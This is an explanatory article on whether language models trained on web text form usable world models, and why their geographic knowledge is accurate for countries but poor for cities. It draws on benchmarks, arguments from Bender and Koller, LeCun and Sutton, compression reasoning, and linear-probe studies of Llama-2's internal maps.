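# Do language models learn a usable model of the world from web text, and why is it better for countries than for cities?

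## World models, web text and the difference between national and city scale

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers make one by training a neural network (a very large formula with adjustable numbers) on trillions of words, many of them from the web. These models answer questions about chemistry, history and geography, but researchers disagree about how they do it. Some think the network has built an internal model of the world that the text describes, while others think it has stored a huge number of associations between words.

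Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 what lies at 7.436403, 5.459255 as part of *GPSBench*, a set of 57,800 test questions about coordinates. GPT-4.1 correctly placed the point in Nigeria but named the city as Akure. The point is in Emure-Ekiti, a much smaller town about 36 km from Akure. Given the coordinates of Villanueva in Colombia, GPT-4.1 got the country and province right but answered Maicao, a larger town elsewhere in the province. In both cases, GPT-4.1 had some idea of where the coordinates were, but not a precise enough one to identify the town.

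### Next-token training

The units that a language model predicts are called tokens: words, or fragments of words. Given all the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that in fact came next in some real document, and the penalty is

$$-\log p(\text{actual next token}).$$

Suppose the text runs "Emure-Ekiti is a town in" and the next word is "Nigeria". The penalty is about 0.7 if the network gave "Nigeria" a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network to reduce that penalty and moves on to the next stretch of text. No step is specific to places or maps, so the network learns geography only to the extent that it helps predict words.

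A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed afterwards, and they hold everything the network has learned. Llama-2-7B, the smallest of a family of models that Meta released in 2023, has about 7 billion parameters. Activations are the temporary numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input. Llama-2-7B computes 4,096 of them per token at each of its 32 layers. Researchers who look for a map inside a language model mostly examine its activations, often with a linear probe, a simple formula that they fit to predict something like latitude from those numbers.

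### Three strengths of "world model"

The idea of a world model predates the field of AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and use it to try out actions before taking them. The term has no agreed definition. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* collects several, some stricter than others, and includes a useful scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. The scale rises from a look-up table, which holds fixed answers to fixed questions, to a map, then to an orrery (a clockwork solar system, which can show where the planets will be next month), and finally to a full simulator, which can answer questions such as what would happen if the Sun were heavier. A map is enough to represent the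 location of towns, because their positions are fixed.

Much of the quarrelling over whether language models have world models comes from people meaning different things by it. For geography it helps to separate three claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. Facts about the world can be decoded from the activations.
2. The network uses that representation when it answers.
3. The representation is coherent enough to support new inferences, such as finding a detour.

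Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, give the decoding claim an exact form. Take a town $w$. Let $\alpha(w)$ be the text that people write for it (its name, say), $f_1$ the part of the network up to some layer, and $g$ a simple function of the activations there. The network contains a world model of location if

$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w))),$$

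where $\varphi(w)$ is the town's true latitude and longitude. In words: looking the town up in an atlas and reading it off the activations give the same answer, at least approximately. The restriction to a simple $g$ carries a lot of weight. With a complicated enough $g$, the researchers' own formula could be doing the geography. Even with a simple one the claim is fairly weak, because counts of which words appear near which others already contain a rough geography. A map in the activations may have come along with the data, with little work by the network, and Li and colleagues therefore add a separate condition for calling a world model "learned".

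Decoding also doesn't show whether the network uses the decoded information, because its answers might depend on a different part of the activations. To test this, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that an earlier team had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the team held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The geographical equivalent would be to alter the activations for a town so that its decoded latitude moves north, then check whether the network's answers about the town's neighbours change too.

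High accuracy at prediction does not guarantee a coherent world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping disks until the board is full. Columns are rarely full during play. A program that picks one at random, with no record of the board, therefore names a legal move in more than 99% of positions, and it appears to know the board when scored only on its next move.

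City streets pose a similar problem, since many turns are legal at many corners, so Vafa and colleagues test longer continuations. If two routes end at the same corner, the model should allow the same onward journeys after both. If they end at different corners, it should allow at least one onward journey after one route and reject it after the other. This matters when a road is closed, because the driver needs to know which corner he is at, however he got there.

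The last of the three claims is mostly tested through behaviour, while the other two concern the inside of the network, and the last can be true without the others. Li and colleagues point out that a look-up table could predict tic-tac-toe positions without error and contain nothing worth calling a model of the game. For a city, the table would have to cover every possible journey and closure, which is impractical, so consistent success on new questions is good, though indirect, evidence of an internal map. A network can also have both a partial map and a set of unrelated rules of thumb, and use both.

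The word "usable" appears in a claim by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, quoted by Mitchell, that a network learns a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world by predicting text. A usable world model supports correct answers to new questions, beyond recall of the training text. The network has to use the representation, which must be as coherent as the question requires. Usability also depends on scale. A representation that is typically wrong by 100 km is accurate enough to tell whether Kano is north of Lagos, since they are about 600 km apart from north to south, but it can't separate Emure-Ekiti from Akure. The same network may therefore have a usable model of Africa without having one of any African city.

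### What "trained only on web text" covers

"Web text" only approximately describes the training data of any real language model. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the first of Meta's Llama models used a mixture of about 1.4 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages but also from books, scientific papers and computer code (4.5%). The mixture is all text, with no photographs, map images, satellite pictures or recordings of anyone's movements. But text can contain coordinates, such as a town's latitude on a web page or the locations in a list of bus stops in a code repository, so text-only training data can still include the numbers someone would need to draw a map.

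Much of the research on internal maps uses Llama-2, which comes close to meeting the condition. According to *Llama 2* (2023), its training text was 2 trillion tokens from publicly available sources, with no data from Meta's own products and extra weight on the most factual sources. Meta did not disclose which sources it used. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open training corpus, tallies what outsiders could learn about Llama-2's data and lists almost nothing under provenance. So when a probe finds coordinates in Llama-2, nobody outside Meta can check how many of them were in the training text.

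The leading models of 2026 are further from being trained on web text alone. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that many current models learn from images, audio and video as well as text. Developers also train them on synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers that turn out well instead of matching the next token of a document. If such a model places a street correctly, it may have learned the location from a picture of a map. Failures are easier to interpret, because if a model trained on text and other data still can't place the street, there is little reason to think that text alone would have been enough.

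Tool use also makes it harder to tell what a model has learned. *Geography According to ChatGPT* (Janowicz, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes how models of 2023 and 2024 worked out the relations between shapes on a map internally, whereas systems of 2025 write a short program that uses a geometry library to compute them. The answers are better, but they are no longer evidence about what the network itself represents. The informative tests for a world model are therefore those in which the model must answer from its parameters, without search, maps or code.

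### Landmark, route and survey knowledge

Research on language models has borrowed a vocabulary that psychologists have used since Siegel and White (1975) to describe how people know a place.

- Landmark knowledge is recognising a distinctive thing: that is the bakery with the blue door.
- Route knowledge is a sequence of moves: turn left at the gas station, then right at the bakery.
- Survey knowledge is map-like: the bakery is 300 metres north-east of the station, so there must be a short cut through the park.

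Siegel and White thought that people acquire landmark, route and survey knowledge in that order, but this claim has not held up well. In *Acquisition of landmark, route, and survey knowledge in a wayfinding task*, Kim and Bock (2020) had 60 adults walk on a treadmill through a virtual city with 30 decision points ten times, and tested them after each round. All three kinds of knowledge grew together from the first round on. The distinction is still useful for sorting questions, because a system can be good at one kind and bad at another. *TurnBack* (2025), a test of whether language models can reverse a walking route, suggests that research has concentrated on landmarks because they are easier to put into words. It also finds that the models it examined lacked map-like survey knowledge.

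These labels were made for people and need care when applied to language models. Truong and colleagues classify the Emure-Ekiti question, which asks for the city at a given coordinate, as landmark knowledge. They define landmark knowledge as involving no distances or spatial relations. But a coordinate is a position relative to the equator and the Greenwich meridian, so a model that has not memorised the city together with its coordinate needs something closer to survey knowledge to answer.

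### Coordinates as ground truth

Latitude measures how far a point is north or south of the equator, from −90 to 90 degrees, and longitude measures how far it is east or west of Greenwich, from −180 to 180. One degree of latitude is about 111 km everywhere. A degree of longitude is about 111 km times the cosine of the latitude, so it shrinks from 111 km at the equator to half that at 60° north. Akure is 0.18 degrees south and 0.27 degrees west of Emure-Ekiti, or about 20 km and 29 km, which gives the 36 km distance mentioned earlier.

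Geography is unusually convenient for the dispute about world models. A town's position has an agreed true value, which surveyors established independently of language models, while most things a model might represent, such as justice or a character's mood, have none. Errors can be measured in kilometres, so a nearly correct answer can be told apart from a badly wrong one. Latitude and longitude also work at every scale. An answer accurate to one degree will usually identify a country, while one decimal place (11 km) identifies a town and three (about 110 metres) a city block. It is also easy to produce so many questions that most of them will never have appeared in any text.

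### The scale gap

Given a coordinate and no tools, language models usually name the right country but the wrong city. Truong and colleagues tested fourteen models and found 59–97% accuracy for countries and 1–23% for cities. Accuracy is no better for streets and addresses, even among models from late 2026. In *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the best model tested without tools scored 12% on questions about one town in Indiana.

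There are five candidate explanations, and they can all be partly true.

- Missing text. Nobody wrote the fact down, or not anywhere that reached the training data.
- Rare text. The fact is there, but in so few documents that training barely registers it.
- The way text statistics work. The words that appear around a town's name (the language, the institutions, the food) are largely common to its whole country. They would sort places into countries and say little about position within one, which is how Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, accounts for much of what probes find.
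- Limited storage. The number of parameters is finite and the number of shops, schools and street corners is vast. Larger models do score better on GPSBench.
- The way the tests are scored. There are around 200 countries to choose from and, in the database behind GPSBench, 32,709 cities. The database also reduces each city to a single point, and a model that names the city next door gets zero.

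## Can text alone teach a system about the physical world? The arguments

Before anyone had measured how well language models locate towns, researchers were already arguing about whether a system could learn about the world from text. Most of the arguments are based on the nature of text or of learning, and are meant to show that a system trained on text must have a world model or must lack one. Nobody designed them to explain the scale gap, so the gap is a fair test of them. An argument that applies equally to Nigeria and to a street corner in Akure can't explain why models do so much better on Nigeria.

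### The octopus

The best-known argument against learning from text comes from Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). The paper grew out of a 2018 Twitter quarrel and, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, won a best-paper award at the ACL conference on computational linguistics.

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. O can make small talk, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only repeat praise that B gave in reply to similar-looking messages. When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, O cannot give a useful answer.

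Bender and Koller define their terms so that the conclusion nearly follows from them. Form is any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is something a speaker can use it to communicate, usually about the world outside language. Training text contains only the $e$ half of each pair, and more text only adds more of that half. They apply the same reasoning to code. A model that has read all the Java programs on GitHub, but has never seen a program's input together with its output, has no way to learn what the programs do.

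Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that GitHub is full of unit tests, short programs that specify what another program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could get part of the meaning of Java from these tests, provided its developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Coordinates in web text seem to offer a similar exception, since a page that lists Akure with its latitude and longitude ties a name to a place. A strict reader of Bender and Koller could reply that the digits are just more form, and that a system with no experience of physical places doesn't know what a degree north is.

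The strict reading is defensible, but it makes the argument much less relevant to maps. Suppose A and B often mention where things are, for example that the spring is 200 paces north of the hut and the palm grove is 100 paces east of the spring. O could work out the island's layout from enough such messages. It could then tell A that the grove is about 224 paces from the hut in a straight line, even though nobody had said so. O still couldn't go ashore and point to the grove, and Bender and Koller make this point when they write that O couldn't pick out a word's referent from a set of physical objects. But their point is about reference, while the definition of a world model that Li and colleagues use concerns structure, and the researchers' own formula links the network's directions to real ones. So O could have a usable map of the island and still lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

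Bender and Koller also predicted how such a system would behave. People constantly say new things, so O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply, and would eventually fail. The prediction looked right at the time. When they asked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, for help with the bear and the sticks, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice on this sort of problem, but this doesn't cleanly refute the prediction, because most of them also learn from images and from rewarded answers, and Bender and Koller exempt systems that are given anything beyond form. Still, a system without access to meaning need not rely on memorised pairs, as the layout of the island shows.

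The octopus argument gives no reason to expect language models to be more accurate about countries than about towns. A model has no direct contact with Nigeria or with Emure-Ekiti, a town there, and receives both names only as text. If this lack of contact were what limited its geography, it should be as inaccurate about countries as about towns.

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) makes a more graded case, dividing what a system can learn from into five "World Scopes": a small body of text, the whole web, perception, physical action and social life. Bisk and colleagues also object that models train on samples treated as independent, without the order in time from which people learn what leads to what. Someone who walks to the station every day passes the bridge, then the bakery, then reaches the station. A network receives web pages about the three separately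 and in no particular order. This suggests that text-trained models will be weaker on routes than on landmarks, and weakest inside cities, where people know places mostly by moving through them. But Bisk and colleagues call for a research programme, and their conclusion sets no limit on how much a system could learn from web text alone.

### How much a child sees

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now runs a company that builds world models from video. His argument compares the amount of text used to train a language model with the amount of visual data a four-year-old has taken in. He gave one version on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A newer one appears in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report on an interview clip. Both assume that the child has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds.

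| | 2024 version | Version reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 10 trillion | 20–30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Flow through the optic nerve | 20 MB per second | 2 MB per second |
| Total seen by age four | about 10¹⁵ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's total divided by text total | about 50 | about 1 |

The child's fiftyfold lead in data over the language model has disappeared, mostly because the estimate for the optic nerve fell by a factor of ten. LeCun concludes from both versions of the comparison that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, but equal byte counts can't support that conclusion. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports the same equal totals from a talk in Paris and adds that a person would need about 400,000 years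 to read the text.

Lex Fridman objected in 2024 that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may carry more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun answered that the environment is far richer than anything people can express in words, and that language is a very approximate record of what they perceive. Both can be right, depending on the subject. A four-year-old with 10¹⁴ bytes of visual experience can find the kitchen and the playground but doesn't know where Chad is. People learn that from maps and books rather than by looking around, and a sentence of thirty-odd bytes is enough to tell someone that Chad is south of Libya.

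Streets are the opposite case, because hardly anyone writes a detailed description of a walk. At 2 MB per second, a ten-minute walk through a town delivers 1.2 gigabytes of visual data, while a thousand-word description of it takes about 6 kilobytes. The bandwidth argument therefore predicts poor knowledge wherever people see much more than they write, which fits the scale gap fairly well. Of the arguments against text, it explains the gap most directly.

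The argument's predictions are less accurate when LeCun states it at full strength. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him calling systems that manipulate language "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". That is hard to reconcile with how often language models name the right country for a coordinate. LeCun could reply that they merely retrieve stored answers, and that a world model has to do more. In the definition he prefers, given in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a world model uses the state of the world at time $t$ and an imagined action to predict the state at $t + 1$. A list of towns and coordinates contains no actions, but given a movement, such as 100 km due north from Akure, it is enough to predict where the traveller ends up. A static description such as a map is therefore fairly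 close to LeCun's kind of world model for geography, but much further from it for a falling bottle.

Training a system on physical experience instead of text also has a practical problem, which is that the data is scarce. A child's experience pairs what the child sees with what the child does, and few records of that kind exist. *From Tokens to States* (2026) estimates that there are roughly a billion such samples, compared with ten trillion tokens of text. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) agrees with LeCun that the diversity of physical experience in the data limits what a system can learn. But it considers the open internet, including its text as well as its images and video, the only source that is currently diverse enough.

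### What people say and what happens

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to what language models predict, however much data they have. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Richard Sutton*, he said that a world model would let a system predict what will happen, whereas language models "have the ability to predict what a person would say". In his view, people have models of the world, and language models mimic people.

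Patel replied that in next-token prediction, a model predicts what comes next and then updates on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, and that next-token prediction doesn't involve the world's response to that action. A person who expects a bakery on the corner and finds a bank changes their mind, but a language model in use can give a wrong direction repeatedly without any change to its parameters. Sutton treats mathematics separately because he considers working out the consequences of assumptions to be more like computation, while the empirical world "has to be learned". So the success of language models at mathematics, which Patel raised, doesn't count against Sutton's argument.

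The obvious weakness of this argument is that people often say what happened. *Sutton's View* (2025), a reply to the interview, points out that language models learn from records left by people who have already explored the world. If a thousand travellers write that they drove north from Lagos and came to Ibadan, the best guess about what a person would say next is also the best guess about which city a driver will reach. The two guesses differ where people are mistaken, have written nothing, or wrote before the world changed. All three are more common for shops than for countries.

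In his 2026 statements, Sutton put more weight on the last of these. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports his "big-world perspective" that the world is too complex for anyone to model in advance, so a system has to keep learning while it is in use. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises a related claim, that any agent's approximations of the world need continuous updating, and adds that Sutton now credits language models with about a quarter of intelligence. This is the most useful form of the objection for geography, because it implies that a network whose parameters no longer change will do worst where the facts are numerous and unstable, and a city has far more such facts than a continent.

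But many street-level facts are old. A school may have stood on the same corner since 1950, and street grids change slowly. If models did well on such places and badly on recent ones, that would strongly support Sutton's explanation. If they do equally poorly on both, the main problem is something other than outdated information.

According to 胡 (2026), *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, an account of a talk in July, Sutton also reserves the word "model" for something that can answer questions like "if I take this job, will I be happy?", and considers simulators of low-level physics far too narrow an idea of a world model. A perfect street map wouldn't qualify by that standard either, so his objection no longer has much to do with whether text can teach geography.

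### Prediction as compression

The main argument in favour of text is that the most efficient way to predict text about a world is to model that world. Ilya Sutskever's best-known illustration is a detective novel that names the culprit on its last page. He argues that a network that predicts the name correctly must have followed the plot. Patel made the same point to Sutton, saying that emulating trillions of tokens would seem to require a world model. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues against Sutton that if you remove the reward from his picture of learning and keep only the prediction error, the system still learns a model of the world, because it has to compress its data.

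The link between prediction and compression is exact. If a model gives a text probability $p$, a suitable code can store that text in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the training penalty in different units. (The penalty of 0.7 for a probability of one half is one bit.) The full cost of storing a body of text includes the model itself:

$$L = L(\text{model}) + L(\text{text} \mid \text{model}).$$

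A more elaborate model is worth having if it shortens the second term by more than it adds to the first.

A system trained on many sentences like "the Central African Republic is south of Chad" could learn the relative positions of 200 countries in two ways. It could store a table with one fact for each ordered pair of countries, which takes 200 × 199 = 39,800 entries. Or it could store a map with a latitude and a longitude for each country, which takes 400 numbers, and work out the direction by subtraction. Adding a new country takes 400 more entries in the table but only two more numbers in the map.

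Comparing the number of table entries with the number of coordinates overstates the map's advantage a little, because a coordinate takes more space than a direction. The table also needs only half its entries, since "Chad is north of the Central African Republic" implies that the Central African Republic is south of Chad. That leaves 19,900 pairs at 3 bits each (one of eight compass directions), or 59,700 bits. A position to the nearest degree takes about 16 bits, so a map of 200 countries needs about 3,200 bits, roughly one-nineteenth as many.

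Even so, a network with 7 billion parameters could easily store 60,000 bits, so it doesn't need a map of countries to save space. A map helps mainly because text mentions only some of the pairs. When a new document compares Chad with Laos for the first time, a table has no entry for them and the network incurs a high penalty, while a map gives the answer. Training keeps presenting new text, so it rewards whatever works on pairs that weren't in earlier text.

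The same arithmetic gives a threshold. If the text states $m$ different relations among $n$ places, a list costs $3m$ bits and a map of countries costs $16n$. The map is cheaper once

$$m > \frac{16n}{3},$$

which for 200 countries is 1,067 relations, about 5% of all pairs. The web surely contains that many.

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) lists 19,838 places in New York, such as schools, churches and housing projects. Locating each one to within 100 metres in a square 50 km across takes about 18 bits. A map therefore takes fewer bits than a list of the relations between places once the text states about 119,000 of them, out of 197 million possible pairs. That is six relations per place, against 5.3 for countries. The threshold is nearly the same for a city as for the world, but people write much less about places within a city. Millions of documents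 mention Nigeria together with its neighbours, its trade routes and its wars, while a public school in Queens may have only a name and an address in a directory. The address nearly fixes the school's location, but only for a system that already has the street in the right place.

The compression argument therefore predicts a map only where the text states enough relations between places. It also implies that a network might learn which country each town is in and no more. Labelling a town with one of 200 countries takes about 8 bits, half as many as a coordinate, and the label answers most questions that compare towns in different countries. If text rarely compares two towns in the same country, the network gains little from placing them more exactly. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this kind of label as a rival explanation for the map they found in Llama-2, and Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis have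 argued that such a map may reflect correlations in the text rather than a model.

Gurnee and Tegmark expected the worst results for New York because most of its places are obscure, and that is what they found. They also suggest that large enough language models could eventually form detailed models of individual cities. The threshold makes that doubtful for cities that few people describe, since a larger network can store more relations but can't recover ones that nobody wrote down.

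The argument establishes that a map is the more compact description, but it only assumes that training will find it. Training makes small adjustments that lower the penalty, and can settle on something else that predicts almost as well. The Connect-4 player with no record of the board shows that lacking a world model can hurt performance very little.

### Do different kinds of data lead to the same representation?

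If compression pushes a network towards the structure of the world, networks that learn from different kinds of data should end up with similar representations, because the data all comes from the same world. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They ran images through vision models and the images' captions through language models that had never seen a picture, then compared each item's nearest neighbours in the two sets of activations. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those in the vision models. But the best agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

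*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) compares five models whose training text contained between 0% and 100% descriptions of the visual world, and asks them about pictures. One question depended on colour constancy, people's tendency to see an object's colour as unchanged when the light changes. The model with 25% visual text gave the right answer and the right explanation, while the models with more visual text got both wrong. This single example is weak evidence against the idea that more visual description always makes a text model better at interpreting pictures.

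Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that two networks trained on different kinds of data can agree only about what both kinds contain. Photographs and prose both record that northern Nigeria is dry and the south is wet, so a vision model and a language model could form the same rough picture of the country. But a photograph of a side street in Kano has no counterpart in prose if nobody has described the street. The hypothesis therefore gives some reason to expect agreement about countries, but very little reason to expect it about streets.

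### An experiment that would separate them

The compression and bandwidth arguments both predict the scale gap, so the gap isn't evidence for one over the other. Their predictions differ on what would happen if somebody wrote the missing text. A network could be trained on plain sentences that state distances and directions between thousands of places in one city, with no pictures and no movement. The compression argument predicts that the network would form a map and answer correctly about pairs of places that no sentence mentioned. LeCun told Fridman that predicting words would most probably not produce a world model because "there's just not enough information there". If he means any text, the network should fail on the new pairs, but if he means only the text that people happen to write, it could succeed and he would still be right about the web.

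Sutton could accept a success too, and add that the map would be wrong as soon as another road closed. Neither success nor failure would refute Bender and Koller's argument, because even a network with an accurate map of the whole city would have been trained without any direct observation of its streets.

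## Maps read out of a model's internal activations

Arguments from principle can show how a map would help a network, but not whether training produces one. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 the names of about 89,000 places and tried to recover each place's latitude and longitude from the model's activations.

### How a linear probe works

The researchers start with places whose coordinates they know. They run each name through the language model and save the activations at its last token, by which point the model has processed the whole name. Each layer of Llama-2-70B, the largest model in the family, produces 8,192 numbers per place, twice as many as a layer of Llama-2-7B.

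Let $A$ be a table of these activations, with one row per place, and $Y$ a table of the true latitudes and longitudes. The probe is a table of weights $W$ that brings $AW$ as close to $Y$ as possible. Gurnee and Tegmark compute it by ridge regression:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^T A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^T Y.$$

The first term is the total squared error of the predicted coordinates. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise fit coincidences in its training data. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Gurnee and Tegmark choose it by leaving out one place at a time and checking how well a probe fitted on the others predicts the missing place's coordinates. The language model's parameters stay fixed while the probe is fitted.

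They then test the probe on places that played no part in the fitting. The score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true latitude or longitude of a place, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average over all places. Perfect predictions score 1. Always answering the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0.

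A high score only requires some weighted sum of activations to be close to the latitude. That can happen in more than one way, so the network doesn't need to have a number for latitude anywhere.

### The map in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark used three lists of places. The first has 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and famous buildings. The second has 29,997 in the contiguous United States, including counties, colleges and zip codes. The third is the list of 19,838 places in New York. These are the $R^2$ scores on unseen places, at a layer 60% of the way through each network:

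| Model | World | United States | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

The scores rise through the first half of the layers and then level off, so the network's processing of a name makes its location easier to extract. But a probe can reach more than half of the world score before any processing. Barenholtz averaged the numbers that Llama-2-7B assigns to the word pieces of each name at its input, and a probe on those averages reached an $R^2$ of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. A more flexible, non-linear probe scores barely higher than the linear one for the world (0.926 with the 70B model) and lower for New York (0.312).

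Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name also made almost no difference. Gurnee and Tegmark explain that the network computes the location whether or not it is requested, because it must support answers to any question that might follow a name. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than they expected.

They also probed Pythia, a family of smaller open models, and got much lower scores. They suspect this is because Pythia was trained on less text, 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2.

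### The same scores in kilometres

$R^2$ is a share of squared error, which makes it hard to picture. If $\sigma$ is the spread (standard deviation) of the true positions, the typical error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1 - R^2}.$$

For the 70B model, $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ is 0.30 for the world, 0.37 for the United States and 0.80 for New York. Converting these to kilometres requires the north–south spread of each list. Round guesses based on the size of each area, not figures from the paper, are 2,500 km for the world, 550 km for the United States and 9 km for New York.

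| | World | United States | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error as a share of the spread | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Assumed north–south spread | 2,500 km | 550 km | 9 km |
| Typical north–south error | 750 km | 200 km | 7 km |

The New York probe is typically off by 7 km, a third of the length of Manhattan, while the world probe is off by 750 km. Relative to the size of the area, though, the New York probe is much worse. Always answering "the middle of the city" would typically give an error of 9 km, so the probe improves on that by only 2 km. The world probe cuts the error from 2,500 km to 750 km.

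The error for New York is also small almost entirely because Gurnee and Tegmark fitted that probe only on places in New York, so its predictions would fall near the city even if Llama-2's activations held little information about location. The world probe would need an $R^2$ of about 0.99999 to get within 7 km.

The New York list covers a smaller area than the world list, and its places are less famous. Every place on the world list has a Wikipedia article that was viewed at least 5,000 times in three years, while a typical New York entry is a building that few people outside its neighbourhood have heard of. The fall from 0.911 to 0.359 therefore combines the effects of a smaller area and rarer names. Probing famous places within one city and obscure villages across the world would separate the two effects.

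### Coordinates or country labels?

A probe could draw a map from Llama-2's activations even if the model contained no latitude or longitude, only a label for each country that switches on for places there. Trained on the researchers' coordinates, the probe would give the Nigeria label a weight of 9 for latitude and 8 for longitude, the Chad label 15 and 19, and so on, which would put every place in the middle of its country. The coordinates would all come from the researchers, and the network would contain only the grouping of places by country.

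Barenholtz calculated that putting every place on the world list at its country's average position gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama-2 probes. So a probe could have reached 0.911 using country labels alone.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this problem by fitting the probe with one country left out, then used it to locate that country's towns. The probe should still work if the network has something like a latitude, but it should fail if the network has only country labels, because the probe never learned a weight for the missing one. They ran the same test with American states and New York boroughs.

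They measured the result by proximity error. For a given place, this is the fraction of all places whose predicted positions lie closer to its true location than its own prediction does. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the 70B model:

| | World, by country | United States, by state | New York, by borough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area included in the fitting | 0.071 | 0.121 | 0.262 |
| Area left out | 0.164 | 0.188 | 0.433 |

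Leaving out a country more than doubles the error but keeps it well below chance level, while leaving out a New York borough raises it most of the way to chance. This suggests that little of whatever Llama-2 has learned about New York carries over from four boroughs to the fifth.

Gurnee and Tegmark's probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the centre of the map but not in the right place. They call this weak evidence for a real map, and they concede that a hierarchy of labels could produce the same result. For example, with Nigeria missing, training the probe on Ghana and Benin would still give a "West Africa" label a sensible weight.

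Barenholtz went further and left out whole continents when fitting the probe. For Llama-2-7B, $R^2$ fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than guessing the average. A network that stored regional labels would probably fail this test, but so would one with a genuine map, because a probe fitted without the Americas has to extrapolate far beyond the longitudes in its training data, and any bend in the network's own coordinates would throw off its estimates.

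After subtracting each country's average to isolate position within countries, Barenholtz found that the probe's predictions correlated only weakly with the truth, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. The activations contain more information about position within countries than this probe recovered. When he removed everything in them that country membership could predict and fitted a new probe to the remainder, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Fitting a probe to the whole world mainly improves its placement of countries, because most of the error is there, and captures little of the order inside them.

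Barenholtz did not rerun the American list, whose results are hard to explain by country labels alone. Every place on the list is in the same country, so a country label can't distinguish one from another, yet the 70B model still scored 0.864. If the model relies on labels, they would have to be for states or smaller regions.

*Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, 2025) provides some direct evidence of regional labels. The researchers ran about 20,000 place names from Britain, Italy and the north-eastern United States through Mistral-7B, an open model, and checked whether neighbouring places produced similar activations. About 15% of the neurons they examined showed a clear spatial pattern, but most of the ones they describe responded to a mix of unrelated areas, such as New York State and Northern Ireland.

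To separate the mixtures, they trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active for places in southern Italy and almost nowhere else, although the input named only the town and its province. Another was active for big cities. Of the 32,768 features, only about 150 were active for any place, and 67 of those, nearly half, had a clear spatial pattern.

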